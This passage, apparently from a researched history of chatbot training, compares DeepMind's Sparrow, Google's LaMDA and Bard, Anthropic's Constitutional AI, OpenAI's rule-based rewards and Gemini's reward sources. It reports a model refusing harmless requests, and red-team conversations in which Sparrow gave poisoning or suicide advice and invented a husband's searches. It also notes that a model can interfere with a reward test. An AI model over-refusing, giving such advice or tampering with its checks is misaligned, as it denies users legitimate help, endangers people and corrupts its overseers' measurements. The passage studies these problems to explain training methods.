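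The last comparison was between the rule model and a general classifier that labels a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Both were trained on the conversations about specific rules. The measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen harmful conversation than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

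| Training data | Rule model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| About 377 conversations | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half as many | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it, which is useful when collecting the data means exposing people to unpleasant text. But the rule model also had the advantage of a question format that draws on what Chinchilla already knows, whereas the general classifier had only a small added layer that produced a score. A fairer test would have given the same model the general rule in words. The result therefore supports DeepMind's whole design more strongly than it supports specific rules on their own.

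A list of specific rules also leaves gaps. Among 566 conversations in which people tried to break the general rule, the researchers found at least 19 with a harm that none of the specific rules covered. In several, DPC gave advice on poisoning someone or on methods of suicide. In another, it offered to reveal what the user's husband had been searching for on Google and then invented the searches. Some of these harms are much worse than needless repetition, which had its own rule. The general rule helps researchers find out which specific rules are missing.

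### Rules that training did not help

Sparrow resisted attacks better than the baselines on most rules, but the training brought no improvement on the five rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes.

Search results may have made some rule breaches look like good answers. Sparrow often found convincing web pages on medical questions, and the team had not blocked forums, where it could find people stating stereotypes. In one conversation, a user who had been slapped asked how to sue, and Sparrow quoted legal websites and explained what to include in the claim. The preference model was trained to reward relevant replies supported by evidence, as this one was, but the rule on legal advice allowed only general information about the law.

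The raters who chose between replies may also have rewarded rule-breaking, since many of them had never worked on the rules. Someone who asks a medical question usually wants an answer, and a rater who hasn't read the rule against medical advice has no reason to prefer a reply that recommends seeing a doctor. If so, the preference reward favored some replies that the rule reward penalized. The reranking formula would have made this worse, because one likely breach barely lowers a reply's score.

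The researchers' remaining explanation is that, to protect raters, they collected less data on these rules. This fits poorly with the paper's counts. Raters gave 1,168 judgements on medical advice and 1,022 on legal advice, but only 517 on threats and 284 on sexual aggression, two rules that are not among the five failures. A shortage of data may have contributed to the failures on stereotypes, microaggressions and insults, which had 515 to 562 judgements each, but it can't be the main reason for the failures on professional advice. Conflicting rewards seem a more likely cause there.

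### Patterns that no single reply reveals

All of Sparrow's rules apply to what the agent says in a particular conversation. Glaese and colleagues call the harms these rules can catch "instance harms" and contrast them with "distributional harms", which appear only across many replies. For example, Sparrow might never say that women make bad scientists but still hardly ever name a woman when people ask about notable scientists. A rater who sees one reply about Isaac Newton has no reason to object. The training reward also scores each reply separately, so it would be the same whether the agent named a man half the time or every time.

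The researchers looked for such patterns with sets of questions designed to reveal reliance on stereotypes. A Winogender question might say that a mechanic told a customer "she" had fixed the car, then ask who "she" is. Leaving aside replies of "I don't know", the bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers) − 1

The bias score runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. After reinforcement learning, the score on Winogender rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10, meaning the share of stereotyped answers rose from 53 to 55 per cent. On the harder part of a similar test, Winobias, the bias was much larger, but training did not affect it. Both DPC and the trained model were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer matched the stereotype.

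The clearest increase was on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some are deliberately ambiguous, so the correct answer is "I don't know". BBQ multiplies the bias score for these questions by the share the model gets wrong, because a biased model does more harm if it answers more often. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

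Most of this increase seems to come from the trained model saying "I don't know" less often. Its accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87 to 65 per cent, so its error rate almost tripled, from 13 to 35 per cent. Dividing the average scores by these error rates gives roughly 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. This rough calculation suggests that the wrong answers did not lean further towards stereotypes. Preference training may explain why the model said "I don't know" less often, because raters tend to reward an agent for answering.

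With its normal script, the agent declined to answer any BBQ question, so the researchers had to show it five answered examples first. The scores therefore reveal a tendency in the model that users might not have seen in this form, which makes the test's practical importance uncertain.

### Who writes the rules, and how many?

DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules with expert help. They hoped that users and affected groups would contribute in future, but warned that such participation brings its own difficulties. Their raters were also a narrow group, since all were graduates living in Britain and 81 per cent were white. The method would work just as well with harmful rules, so Glaese and colleagues argue that developers must decide who controls the rules and whether the people affected can see them.

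The team had hundreds or thousands of rules in mind and expected that the reward models would need a new design to handle them. Human raters are a tighter limit than the models, because checking a conversation against a long list of rules takes more raters or more time. The team believed that experiments with people could show how detailed the rules should be.

### Discussion as a way of judging

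The researchers had chosen conversation partly because they hoped it would later help people judge AI behaviour, and they give an example of such a discussion from their own work. A user trying to trick Sparrow asked for help finding a boyfriend, then asked for someone kind, "like you". Sparrow answered that it could not feel love and was clearly not a male. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said. The first agreed and called the conversation pretty good. Someone else then noticed that "clearly not a male" could suggest that Sparrow had some other gender. It took several people to see that, in a conversation of four messages, Sparrow had followed the rule they were discussing but might have broken another.

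Capable dialogue agents might supply such corrections, either by debating each other or by helping a person clarify what they mean. The evidence available in 2022 was mixed. In an OpenAI experiment, written critiques had helped people find flaws in summaries, but Glaese and colleagues cite a study by Parrish and colleagues in which explanations did not make people more accurate. They also note that people often hold on to strong beliefs despite good evidence against them, so a correct argument may not be enough. Sparrow's raters saw quotations but had no agent to discuss the replies with, so the project did not test whether such help works.

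### Later methods that train on written rules

*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model, in two stages. In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, criticises its answers according to a written principle and rewrites them. A language model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produces pairs of answers, and another model chooses the better one according to a principle. These choices and human choices about helpfulness are used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning.

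Anthropic used only about ten principles, partly for transparency, because anyone can read a short list but tens of thousands of human labels are hard to summarise. It also wanted to stop the assistant from evading sensitive questions. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human judgements of harm, although Anthropic had instructed them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The paper cites Sparrow for the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and as one of several examples of RLHF. Anthropic's researchers therefore knew of Sparrow, but the citations don't show that they took the idea of written principles from it.

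The connection is clearer at OpenAI, where Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe Sparrow as the work most related to their *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Like DeepMind, they divide good behaviour into specific rules, and they criticise *Constitutional AI* for principles so general that the model has to decide what counts as harmful. They report that language models, too, are more accurate when answering one narrow question than when applying a long policy all at once.

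Their rules consist of simple statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the training reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where φ₁ to φ_N are mostly these probabilities and w₁ to w_N are weights. To set the weights, the researchers have a model write replies of known quality. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a lecturing tone, and one reply that provides the forbidden content. They then choose weights that put the total rewards in the right order. If the helpfulness model gave the forbidden reply 3 points and the perfect refusal 1, for example, the rules would have to favour the refusal by more than 2.

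This addresses a weakness in Sparrow's design, which gave all rules equal weight and had no step to ensure that a popular but harmful reply scored below a safe one. The method also needs far less human labour. DeepMind collected over 14,000 probing conversations, while Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies and used them to improve the grading model's instructions. Changing a rule requires rewriting those instructions and refitting the weights, but no new human ratings. However, the method needs a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the smallest.

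OpenAI compared the results using an F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness and is low if either is low. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, a model trained on human safety judgements scored 91.7, and a model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, scored 95.8. The human-trained model's main fault was refusing harmless requests. Because rule-based rewards beat no safety training by only 1.3 points, the comparison is better evidence against OpenAI's particular human data than against human judgement in general. For example, some annotators had preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

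Automated graders can check more rules than people can, but they don't resolve who should write the rules. *Constitutional AI* describes its principles as chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommends that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and don't study how to design one.

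## LaMDA and Bard: why Google's products began with other methods

While DeepMind was training GopherCite, another group of Google researchers was building LaMDA, a language model for conversation. They also relied on human judgement, but had people label replies one at a time instead of choosing between them, and used no reinforcement learning. Google's first public chatbot, Bard, ran on a version of LaMDA when it opened in March 2023. By then Google had apparently added RLHF, so LaMDA's design is the main thing to explain.

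### Meena and its successor

Google researchers presented a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, and at least four of the paper's eleven authors later worked on LaMDA. Meena drafted several replies and showed the one with the best score, which depended on the probability the model assigned to it. The researchers used human judgement only to test the result. Raters marked whether each reply was sensible, which included not contradicting anything said earlier, and whether it was specific to the conversation.

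The specificity test prevents a chatbot from scoring well with bland answers alone. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70 per cent on sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models.

The largest LaMDA model has 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and learned from 1.56 trillion words of web text and public conversations. Making the model bigger improved the quality of its replies but barely improved their safety. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this, because a model that learns to predict text will also reproduce the unsafe parts. They therefore trained LaMDA on people's answers to the kind of question used to test Meena.

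They also added a third measure of quality, interestingness. A chatbot asked how to throw a ball could reply that you pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific. A more satisfying reply would describe how to swing the arm and when to let go.

### What the crowdworkers judged

Crowdworkers and volunteers talked to LaMDA, and crowdworkers then labelled or corrected its replies:

| Purpose | Conversations | Turns | What people did |
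|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6,400 | 121,000 | Marked replies as sensible, specific and interesting, or not |
| Safety | 8,000 | 48,000 | Marked whether replies violated any safety objective |
| Use of sources | 4,000 | 40,000 | Wrote search queries and corrected replies |
| Use of sources | 1,000 | 9,000 | Marked queries and corrections as right or wrong |

Thoppilan and colleagues report 121,000 quality turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller figure is almost exactly half the larger, so it may include only LaMDA's turns.

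Five people judged the quality of each reply, and it counted as sensible if at least three of them said it was. A reply that was not sensible automatically failed on specificity, and one that was not specific automatically failed on interestingness, so a model could not get credit for a reply that was surprising but made no sense.

For safety, the researchers listed 22 kinds of content to avoid, grouped under harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. Some participants chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics, and others tried to provoke violations. Three people then judged each reply. It counted as safe only if, for each kind of content, at least two of them found no violation.

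LaMDA therefore had written rules eight months before Sparrow, and many covered the same topics, such as hateful statements and medical or financial advice. But LaMDA's developers merged the judgements on all the objectives into a single safety label. They call this a key limitation, since it leaves little room to separate the objectives or give some more weight than others. The list also has no rules like Sparrow's against posing as a person. In one demonstration, LaMDA played Mount Everest and told a user that Edmund Hillary was 33 when he "first reached the top of me".

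### How the labels shape a reply

LaMDA uses the same network to write replies and to rate them. Each training example for rating contains the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality and the crowdworkers' rating, in that order, and the model learns to predict the rating. Rating a draft takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, and only has to process a few more words. Sparrow's rule model saves computing in a similar way.

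After discarding the drafts that seem unsafe, LaMDA ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the estimated chance that crowdworkers would say the reply has that quality. The researchers chose the weight of three because it worked well on all their measures.

LaMDA uses these scores to choose among its drafts, but they do not change how it writes. Its writing changes only when it is trained to imitate the dialogue that the classifiers selected and the crowdworkers who looked up claims and corrected its replies.

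Those corrections taught LaMDA to check its own drafts. When a user asked what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures, LaMDA first drafted a claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is implausible because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names, found no support for the claim, and repeated the search to get the next result. It then replaced the claim with a statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and added a link. LaMDA can also use a calculator and a translator. A developer can limit how many queries it makes, and the limit here was four.

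### Did it work?

Sources supported 73.2 per cent of the replies in which LaMDA made claims about the outside world. LaMDA gave a link in 65 per cent of the cases that needed one. These figures are not directly comparable with Sparrow's 78 per cent for supported and plausible replies, because LaMDA's raters could consult any known source, while Sparrow's raters relied only on the passage they saw.

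LaMDA's replies were sensible 92.3 per cent of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that without fine-tuning, a model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. LaMDA also scored higher than crowdworkers on interestingness, though the researchers note that the workers had little training and no incentive to write interesting replies. It remained well behind the crowdworkers in safety and in its use of sources.

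The team also compared LaMDA with the version that had learned only to predict text, giving both the same opening messages to set up a role:

| Role | Helpful replies, before fine-tuning | Helpful replies, LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% |
| Music recommendation | 31% | 57% |

The opening messages alone got both versions to play their parts, with 84 to 91 per cent of replies in character. Fine-tuning mainly made the replies more useful, but about 30 per cent of the replies given while playing Mount Everest contained facts that crowdworkers could not trace to a source.

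LaMDA's safety test was easier than Sparrow's in one respect. Thoppilan and colleagues set aside some of the provocative conversations they had collected earlier and had the finished model continue them. Sparrow's testers talked to the finished agent and could change tactics when an attack failed. LaMDA's developers also noticed that most of their participants found common problems but not rare ones.

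### One message through both systems

LaMDA and Sparrow both used labels from human raters, and Sparrow's raters labelled rule-breaking. Sparrow also used reinforcement learning and comparisons between replies, while LaMDA used neither.

| | LaMDA | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of quality | A label for each reply | A choice among several replies |
| Judgements of safety | One label covering all objectives | A separate judgement for each rule |
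| Changes to the model's writing | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| Choice of reply | Safety filter, then ranking by quality | Preference and rule scores multiplied together |
| Use of search | Checks and corrects a draft | Searches first, then writes |

Suppose a user writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to take. Each system produces the same three drafts. Draft A recommends a painkiller and a dose. Draft B notes that three days is a long time and suggests seeing a doctor. Draft C only expresses sympathy. All the numbers below are invented, but the formulas are the real ones:

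| Draft | LaMDA: chance of being safe | LaMDA: quality | Sparrow: preference factor | Sparrow: rule factor | Sparrow: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: painkiller | 0.10 | 4.05 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| B: see a doctor | 0.95 | 3.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C: sympathy | 0.99 | 3.35 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

With a safety threshold of 0.8, LaMDA would discard draft A and show draft B. Under Sparrow, A has only a 0.1 chance of following the rule on medical advice, but the formula takes the 23rd root of the combined rule scores, so this lowers A's total by only a tenth. Sparrow still chooses A because people like a direct answer.

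LaMDA's filter is thus closer to the side-constraints of the 2018 agenda, which were meant to block a bad action however attractive it looked. Sparrow's real results also support using a hard filter, since training brought no improvement on medical advice. But a hard filter depends heavily on a single estimate. If LaMDA's classifier had mistakenly put A's safety at 0.85, A would have passed and then been chosen for its quality. Raising the threshold would catch more such mistakes, but it would also block more harmless replies.

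Sparrow has the advantage during training, because reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to produce replies that score badly. LaMDA's classifiers can reject a draft every time it appears, but this doesn't make the model less likely to write it again.

Comparisons also remain informative as a system improves. Once more than nine replies in ten are sensible, the label does little to separate two sensible replies, but a person can still pick the better one. The advantage of labels is that "safe" or "unsafe" means something for a single reply, so a developer can set a threshold on the score. This is harder with preference scores because they have no natural zero.

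### What Bard used at launch

Google announced Bard in February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, the company said it would start with a much smaller version of LaMDA that needed significantly less computing power, so that more people could use it and send feedback.

Google employees tested Bard first. According to The Decoder, Google told them not to describe Bard as a person or give it emotions when they rewrote poor answers. They were to give a thumbs-down to hateful answers and to any that gave legal, medical or financial advice, and leave these for the Bard team. Sparrow had rules on all these subjects, but LaMDA's objectives already covered most of them, so the similarity doesn't show that Google borrowed from DeepMind.

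Bard opened to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, describe the model behind it as a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA". They write that Google was using "human feedback and evaluation" to improve its systems, but do not specify whether this meant LaMDA's labels, employees' rewrites or RLHF.

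The clearest evidence from launch day of how Bard was trained is an MIT Technology Review article, which SecurityInfoWatch republished as *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023). The article states that Bard, like ChatGPT and GPT-4, was "fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback". Its reporter had seen a demonstration at Google's London offices and interviewed two Google executives.

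Google confirmed the use of RLHF in *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023), which also describes reranking. A Bard director told Search Engine Journal that Google published the overview when it launched Bard, but the company kept revising it. The version that confirms RLHF dates from 19 October 2023, so the passage could have been added after launch. Still, the overview and the launch-day article together make it very likely that preference training was part of Bard from the start.

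Google has said much less about how it did this training. None of these accounts includes who compared the answers, how many comparisons they made, or how much the training improved Bard, so nobody outside the company could judge Bard's training as they could Sparrow's. Jacob Devlin, a Google researcher, also claimed that Bard had learned from ChatGPT data. Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)* records the claim and Google's denial. If the claim were true, Bard would also have picked up some effects of OpenAI's preference training by imitating ChatGPT.

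Bard showed users up to three drafts of an answer and let them pick one. Jack Krawczyk, a product director, told MIT Technology Review that this was because a single answer can seem too authoritative, though it looks like a way to collect comparisons. Bard also limited the length of conversations, because language models tend to behave more strangely in long ones, and it refused to give medical information.

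SecurityInfoWatch reported that Bard did not look up search results at launch, and that a "Google It" button sent users to the search engine instead. If so, the product lacked the fact-checking step that had given LaMDA its best results with sources. The National's *How to get access to Google's Bard AI chatbot* (2023), however, reported that Bard gave real-time answers but rarely cited sources. Either way, users had less to check an answer against than Sparrow's raters did.

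### The Sparrow beta that did not appear

DeepMind had no plans to release Sparrow when it presented the system in September 2022. ChatGPT followed two months later and quickly became popular. Demis Hassabis discussed a possible release of Sparrow in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (12 January 2023). According to the passage quoted in the forum post *Linkpost TIME article DeepMind's CEO helped take AI*, DeepMind was "considering" a private beta, a trial for invited users, some time in 2023.

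According to the magazine, the delay came about because DeepMind wanted to work on features that ChatGPT lacked and that relied on reinforcement learning, such as citing sources. Hassabis added that it was "right to be cautious". Citing sources is a slightly odd reason for the delay, because Sparrow could already show evidence for its answers. But that evidence did not always support the answers, so DeepMind may have wanted something more reliable before giving the public access.

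The plan still seemed to be in place in the following weeks. In early February, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023) reported that DeepMind was working to compete with ChatGPT. On 2 March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) still described a wider release of Sparrow as expected that year. Axios attributed this to what Hassabis had told Time, so it is not independent confirmation, and it turned "considering" into a firmer promise.

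Google opened Bard less than three weeks later, and in April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a Sparrow beta, publicly cancelled one or explained what happened to the plan. The most likely reason there was no beta is that Google did not need a second chatbot competing with Bard, but this is an inference from the dates. DeepMind's language-model researchers were also starting to work more closely with Google's. Analytics India Magazine reported that Blueshift, a Google research team, was joining DeepMind's work on language models. Sparrow may also not have been ready, since its developers had considered it only a proof of concept.

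### Why did Google begin without preference training?

Thoppilan and colleagues do not explain why they left out comparisons and reinforcement learning, and no first-hand account from LaMDA's designers seems to explain it either. Each possible explanation therefore combines documented facts with an inference about why they made the choice.

DeepMind and Google wanted different things from a chatbot. The Sparrow team chose dialogue partly because they hoped conversations could lead to "better judgments of AI behaviour", according to a statement quoted by The Decoder. Thoppilan and colleagues wanted practical dialogue systems and tested LaMDA in education and music recommendation. They called their work a recipe for eventually making production-ready versions.

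These aims do more to explain why DeepMind used reward modeling than why Google did not. A company that wants a useful product has good reason to train it on people's preferences, as ChatGPT soon showed. The two groups' aims also overlapped. Thoppilan and colleagues describe their safety work as a process for "AI value alignment, at a high level", and Hassabis was willing to consider Sparrow as a product.

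Many outsiders have pointed to Google's fear for its reputation. *Google Invites Public To Test Drive Its AI Chatbot Bard* (Mello, 2023) quotes an analyst who thought Google's brand had more to lose than its competitors' brands. The fear had some basis, as Google's market value fell by $100 billion after Bard made a factual error in a promotional clip in February 2023. The Decoder suggested that Google also worried a chatbot that answers questions directly might hurt its search business.

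Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later worked on LaMDA at Google, claims in ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'* that Google came close to launching its own chatbot before OpenAI did. He was speaking years later as head of AI at Microsoft, a competitor, so the claim needs some caution, but it fits the wider history. According to *Book review*, an online review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, AI companies were generally cautious about releases until ChatGPT succeeded. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after that.

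Caution can explain why Google kept Meena and LaMDA from the public. It doesn't explain well how Google trained them, because a company afraid of embarrassing answers should be more interested in a training method that makes such answers rarer. At most, caution might have made Google favor filters that remove suspect replies outright. Google's choice of filters is documented, but this motive for it is a guess.

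Cost and simplicity are more plausible reasons to avoid reinforcement learning. LaMDA needs only one network, trained on examples of text, whereas training Sparrow involved five. Thoppilan and colleagues describe collecting labels as "expensive, time consuming, and complex", and Google said it chose a small LaMDA for Bard to save computing power.

The number of labels Google collected, however, is evidence against this explanation. Even using the smaller count of 61,000 replies, each judged by five people, LaMDA's developers collected about 305,000 ratings of quality. DeepMind collected roughly 50,000 comparisons and 27,500 rule judgements for Sparrow. Reranking also uses extra computing power for every reply, and before it was fine-tuned, LaMDA drafted 16 replies for each one it showed. Google's wish to save computing power explains the size of Bard's model but not the way Google trained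 it. LaMDA's team may still have wanted to avoid a complicated method, but they do not say so.

The two organisations were separate. Google DeepMind describes Brain as a group that started in 2011 to explore how AI could transform Google's products. Patel, introducing an interview with Hassabis, notes that the two groups were not necessarily compatible or focused on the same things. Separate teams tend to build on their own earlier work, and LaMDA clearly drew on Meena, including for its drafting and ranking of replies and its definitions of "sensible" and "specific".

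But separation did not keep LaMDA's researchers from knowing about DeepMind's work. They cite "Alignment of Language Agents", the 2021 paper by DeepMind's safety researchers, and the paper on Gopher. The 2017 experiments had been public for years, and OpenAI and DeepMind had collaborated on them despite being separate companies, so Brain could have adopted the method too. Separation probably explains why nobody made Brain use reward modeling, but not why Brain did not want to.

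The remaining explanation, timing, fits the evidence best. LaMDA's paper appeared in January 2022, before the papers on GopherCite, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow. LaMDA's developers must have designed the system and collected the labels well before then. When they chose their methods, nobody had published strong evidence that reinforcement learning on preferences produced a better general conversational assistant.

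By September 2021, OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning improved its largest model's summaries of books more than imitation did, which could have given Google's team a reason to try it on conversation. But the closest comparison to LaMDA was WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021 and which Thoppilan and colleagues cite as a system that learns to imitate people. In WebGPT's tests, reranking worked better than reinforcement learning. Those results would have given a team whose chatbot already ranked its drafts little reason to switch to reinforcement learning.

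Google's later behaviour supports this explanation too. ChatGPT showed everyone the value of preference training in late November 2022, and Google was apparently using the same method in Bard less than four months later. If cost or a dislike of reinforcement learning had been the main obstacle, Google would probably have taken longer to adopt it.

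## How preference learning entered Gemini

On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it would combine DeepMind with the Brain team. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis explained the reasons to employees in *Google DeepMind*. Pichai expected that pooling the researchers and giving them Google's computing power would speed up progress. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, wrote that the work needed greater speed and simpler decision-making. Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist, would help lead its most important technical projects, starting with a series of models that handle images and sound as well as text, which Google released as Gemini.

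Neither man mentioned preference training. Bard had apparently used RLHF since it opened a month before the merger, so the merger can't have introduced the method to Google's products. It did put Sparrow's developers under the same management as the researchers who built Google's own language models. Pichai announced a further consolidation of teams a year later in *Building for our AI future*.

### Cheaper ways to learn from preferences

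Reinforcement learning against a reward model is awkward to run, because the policy has to keep writing new answers while other large models score them. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), a team at Google, showed that a language model could learn from people's choices without it. The simplest version of their method trains directly on recorded pairs of answers, with the loss

max(0, δ − log P(chosen) + log P(rejected)) − λ log P(reference)

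Here P is the probability that the model would write a given answer, and δ is the lead the chosen answer should have over the rejected one. The last term rewards the model for staying close to a good example, and λ sets its weight. Suppose δ is 1 and the chosen answer leads by 0.4. The first term is then 0.6, and training widens the lead. Once the lead reaches 1, the first term is zero and no longer affects training.

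Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using choices that OpenAI had collected for a different model. It clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning and was competitive with earlier RLHF, but was simpler and needed less computing power. However, when training uses only recorded choices, nobody judges the new mistakes the model makes as it changes. Frozen reward models had failed in Atari games for a similar reason.

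Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), also at Google, kept reinforcement learning but replaced the human raters with a language model. In *RLAIF*, the language model chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned from its choices. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a fine-tuned model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when humans made the choices. When people compared the two kinds of summary directly, they liked them equally. In a later version of the paper, the language model scored answers during training, without a separate reward model.

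A language model can judge summaries of short posts fairly well, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to judge. The two papers are also not evidence of what Google did in its products, though Gemini's later training includes something very similar to a language model that scores answers directly.

### How Google trained the first Gemini models

Google DeepMind released Gemini in December 2023. HackerNoon's *Gemini* reproduces what appears to be the original technical report, in which the developers describe supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF with a reward model. They gave a fuller account in a revised edition of *Gemini* (2023), which dates from after February 2024, when Google renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini. It has four steps:

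1. The developers collect prompts that represent real uses, including longer conversations. Some come from paid suppliers or licensed data, and others are synthetic.
2. The model learns to imitate good responses. Experts write some of these, and a model writes others, which people sometimes review or correct.
3. People judge several possible responses to a prompt, by comparing them or by rating them one at a time. Reward models learn from these judgements.
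4. The model trains against the reward models by reinforcement learning. The developers then evaluate the results, collect more feedback and improve the reward models.

This is reward modeling in the sense of the 2018 agenda, combined with imitation. Google's researchers give a version of the agenda's second assumption as a reason for using comparisons. They found that for many capabilities, people can choose between responses more easily than they can write an ideal one. They also found that the value of the feedback depended greatly on which prompts they used and how they produced the candidate responses. Leike and colleagues had expected this problem when they warned about feedback from the wrong distribution.

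The fourth step is the online feedback that had protected the Atari agents. The researchers write that reinforcement learning "continually pushes the boundaries" of the reward model, and that new data then improves it. They don't report how often they repeated the cycle or whether they found reward hacking.

The Gemini report also gives little evidence of how much RLHF helped. For text, it reports only further gains over fine-tuning alone. For questions about images, raters compared the model with and without RLHF on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero is a tie. They found a real but modest improvement, with the RLHF version scoring 0.223 (±0.06), about 15 per cent of the way from a tie to the highest possible score.

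### Programs, critics and people as judges

By 2025, human choices were only one source of reward. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google spent more computing power on reinforcement learning and concentrated on two other sources. One is verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, as is possible for much code and mathematics. The other is rewards from a language model that judges the response.

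For safety and helpfulness, the team used what it calls reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The human feedback comes through a reward model trained on people's judgements, mostly comparisons between responses. The critic is a language model prompted to grade each response against a rubric.

Suppose a user asks for a customer apology of under 100 words that doesn't admit legal liability. A program can count the words. A critic can check whether the text admits liability, if the rubric includes that requirement. A reward model can estimate which of two acceptable drafts people would rather send, even if nobody has listed the reasons for that preference.

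| Source of reward | What developers have to supply | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A test or a correct answer | The test misses bad solutions, or the model finds a way to interfere with it |
| Critic | A rubric | The rubric leaves something out, or the critic misjudges the response |
| Reward model | People's judgements of responses | Raters reward style over substance, or the response is unlike any they judged |

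A critic needs no new human data. If developers find that it misses a certain kind of bad response, they can rewrite the rubric and test the change on old responses. Sparrow's rule model, by contrast, had learned from about 27,500 human judgements. Using a critic greatly reduces data collection, but it gives more influence to the few people who write the rubric and makes the training depend on how well the critic applies it.

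Human preferences also serve as a test of the finished model. Google's researchers cite scores from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because these scores use the same scale as Elo ratings in chess, we can convert the difference into the chance that a person prefers the newer model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−122/400)) = 0.67

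People can therefore be expected to choose Gemini 2.5 Pro about two times in three. The researchers credit this to a combination of better data, more computing power and improved algorithms, so the score does not show how much any one kind of reward contributed.

### How much of this came from Sparrow?

Gemini 2.5's training combined a human reward model with a critic, which closely resembles Sparrow's combination of a preference reward and a rule reward. Like Sparrow's rules, Google's written policies for Gemini prohibit hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. Under two further guidelines, Gemini should fulfil a request unless no helpful answer is possible within the policies, and if it has to refuse, it should do so respectfully and without assuming that the user meant harm.

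Sparrow was required to suggest a doctor instead of giving medical advice, while Gemini may give advice as long as it does not contradict the scientific or medical consensus. Gemini's rule is probably easier to train on, because the model no longer has to withhold the answer that most people want. DeepMind's training had failed to make Sparrow break its medical rule less often, perhaps because raters liked direct answers.

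Gemini can also look for evidence. Sparrow wrote a reply from one short passage, while the newer Gemini models, according to *Gemini 2.5*, can search, reason about what they find and send follow-up queries to check whether an answer is right. This is closer to LaMDA's repeated checking. A first-generation Gemini model trained to use tools answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly on Realtime QA, a test about current events, compared with 39.2 per cent for the same model without tools. Google's researchers do not mention asking raters whether answers were "supported and plausible", the test used for both GopherCite and Sparrow.

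These similarities don't prove that Gemini's methods came from Sparrow. *Gemini* cites Anthropic's work in its account of RLHF, and cites both Anthropic and LaMDA on balancing creativity, factuality and safety. For Gemini 2.5, Google's researchers had models revise unsafe or needlessly unhelpful answers using a method "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", Anthropic's approach to training on written principles. The influence of DeepMind's earlier safety work is clearest in automated red teaming, where Google's researchers cite the 2022 experiments of Perez and colleagues.

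Amelia Glaese, the first author of the Sparrow paper, is also among Gemini's listed authors, and experience from Sparrow probably carried over through people like her. But the list has well over a thousand names and does not show who chose the training method. By late 2023, any large laboratory would also have had reason to use RLHF, even without Sparrow's developers.

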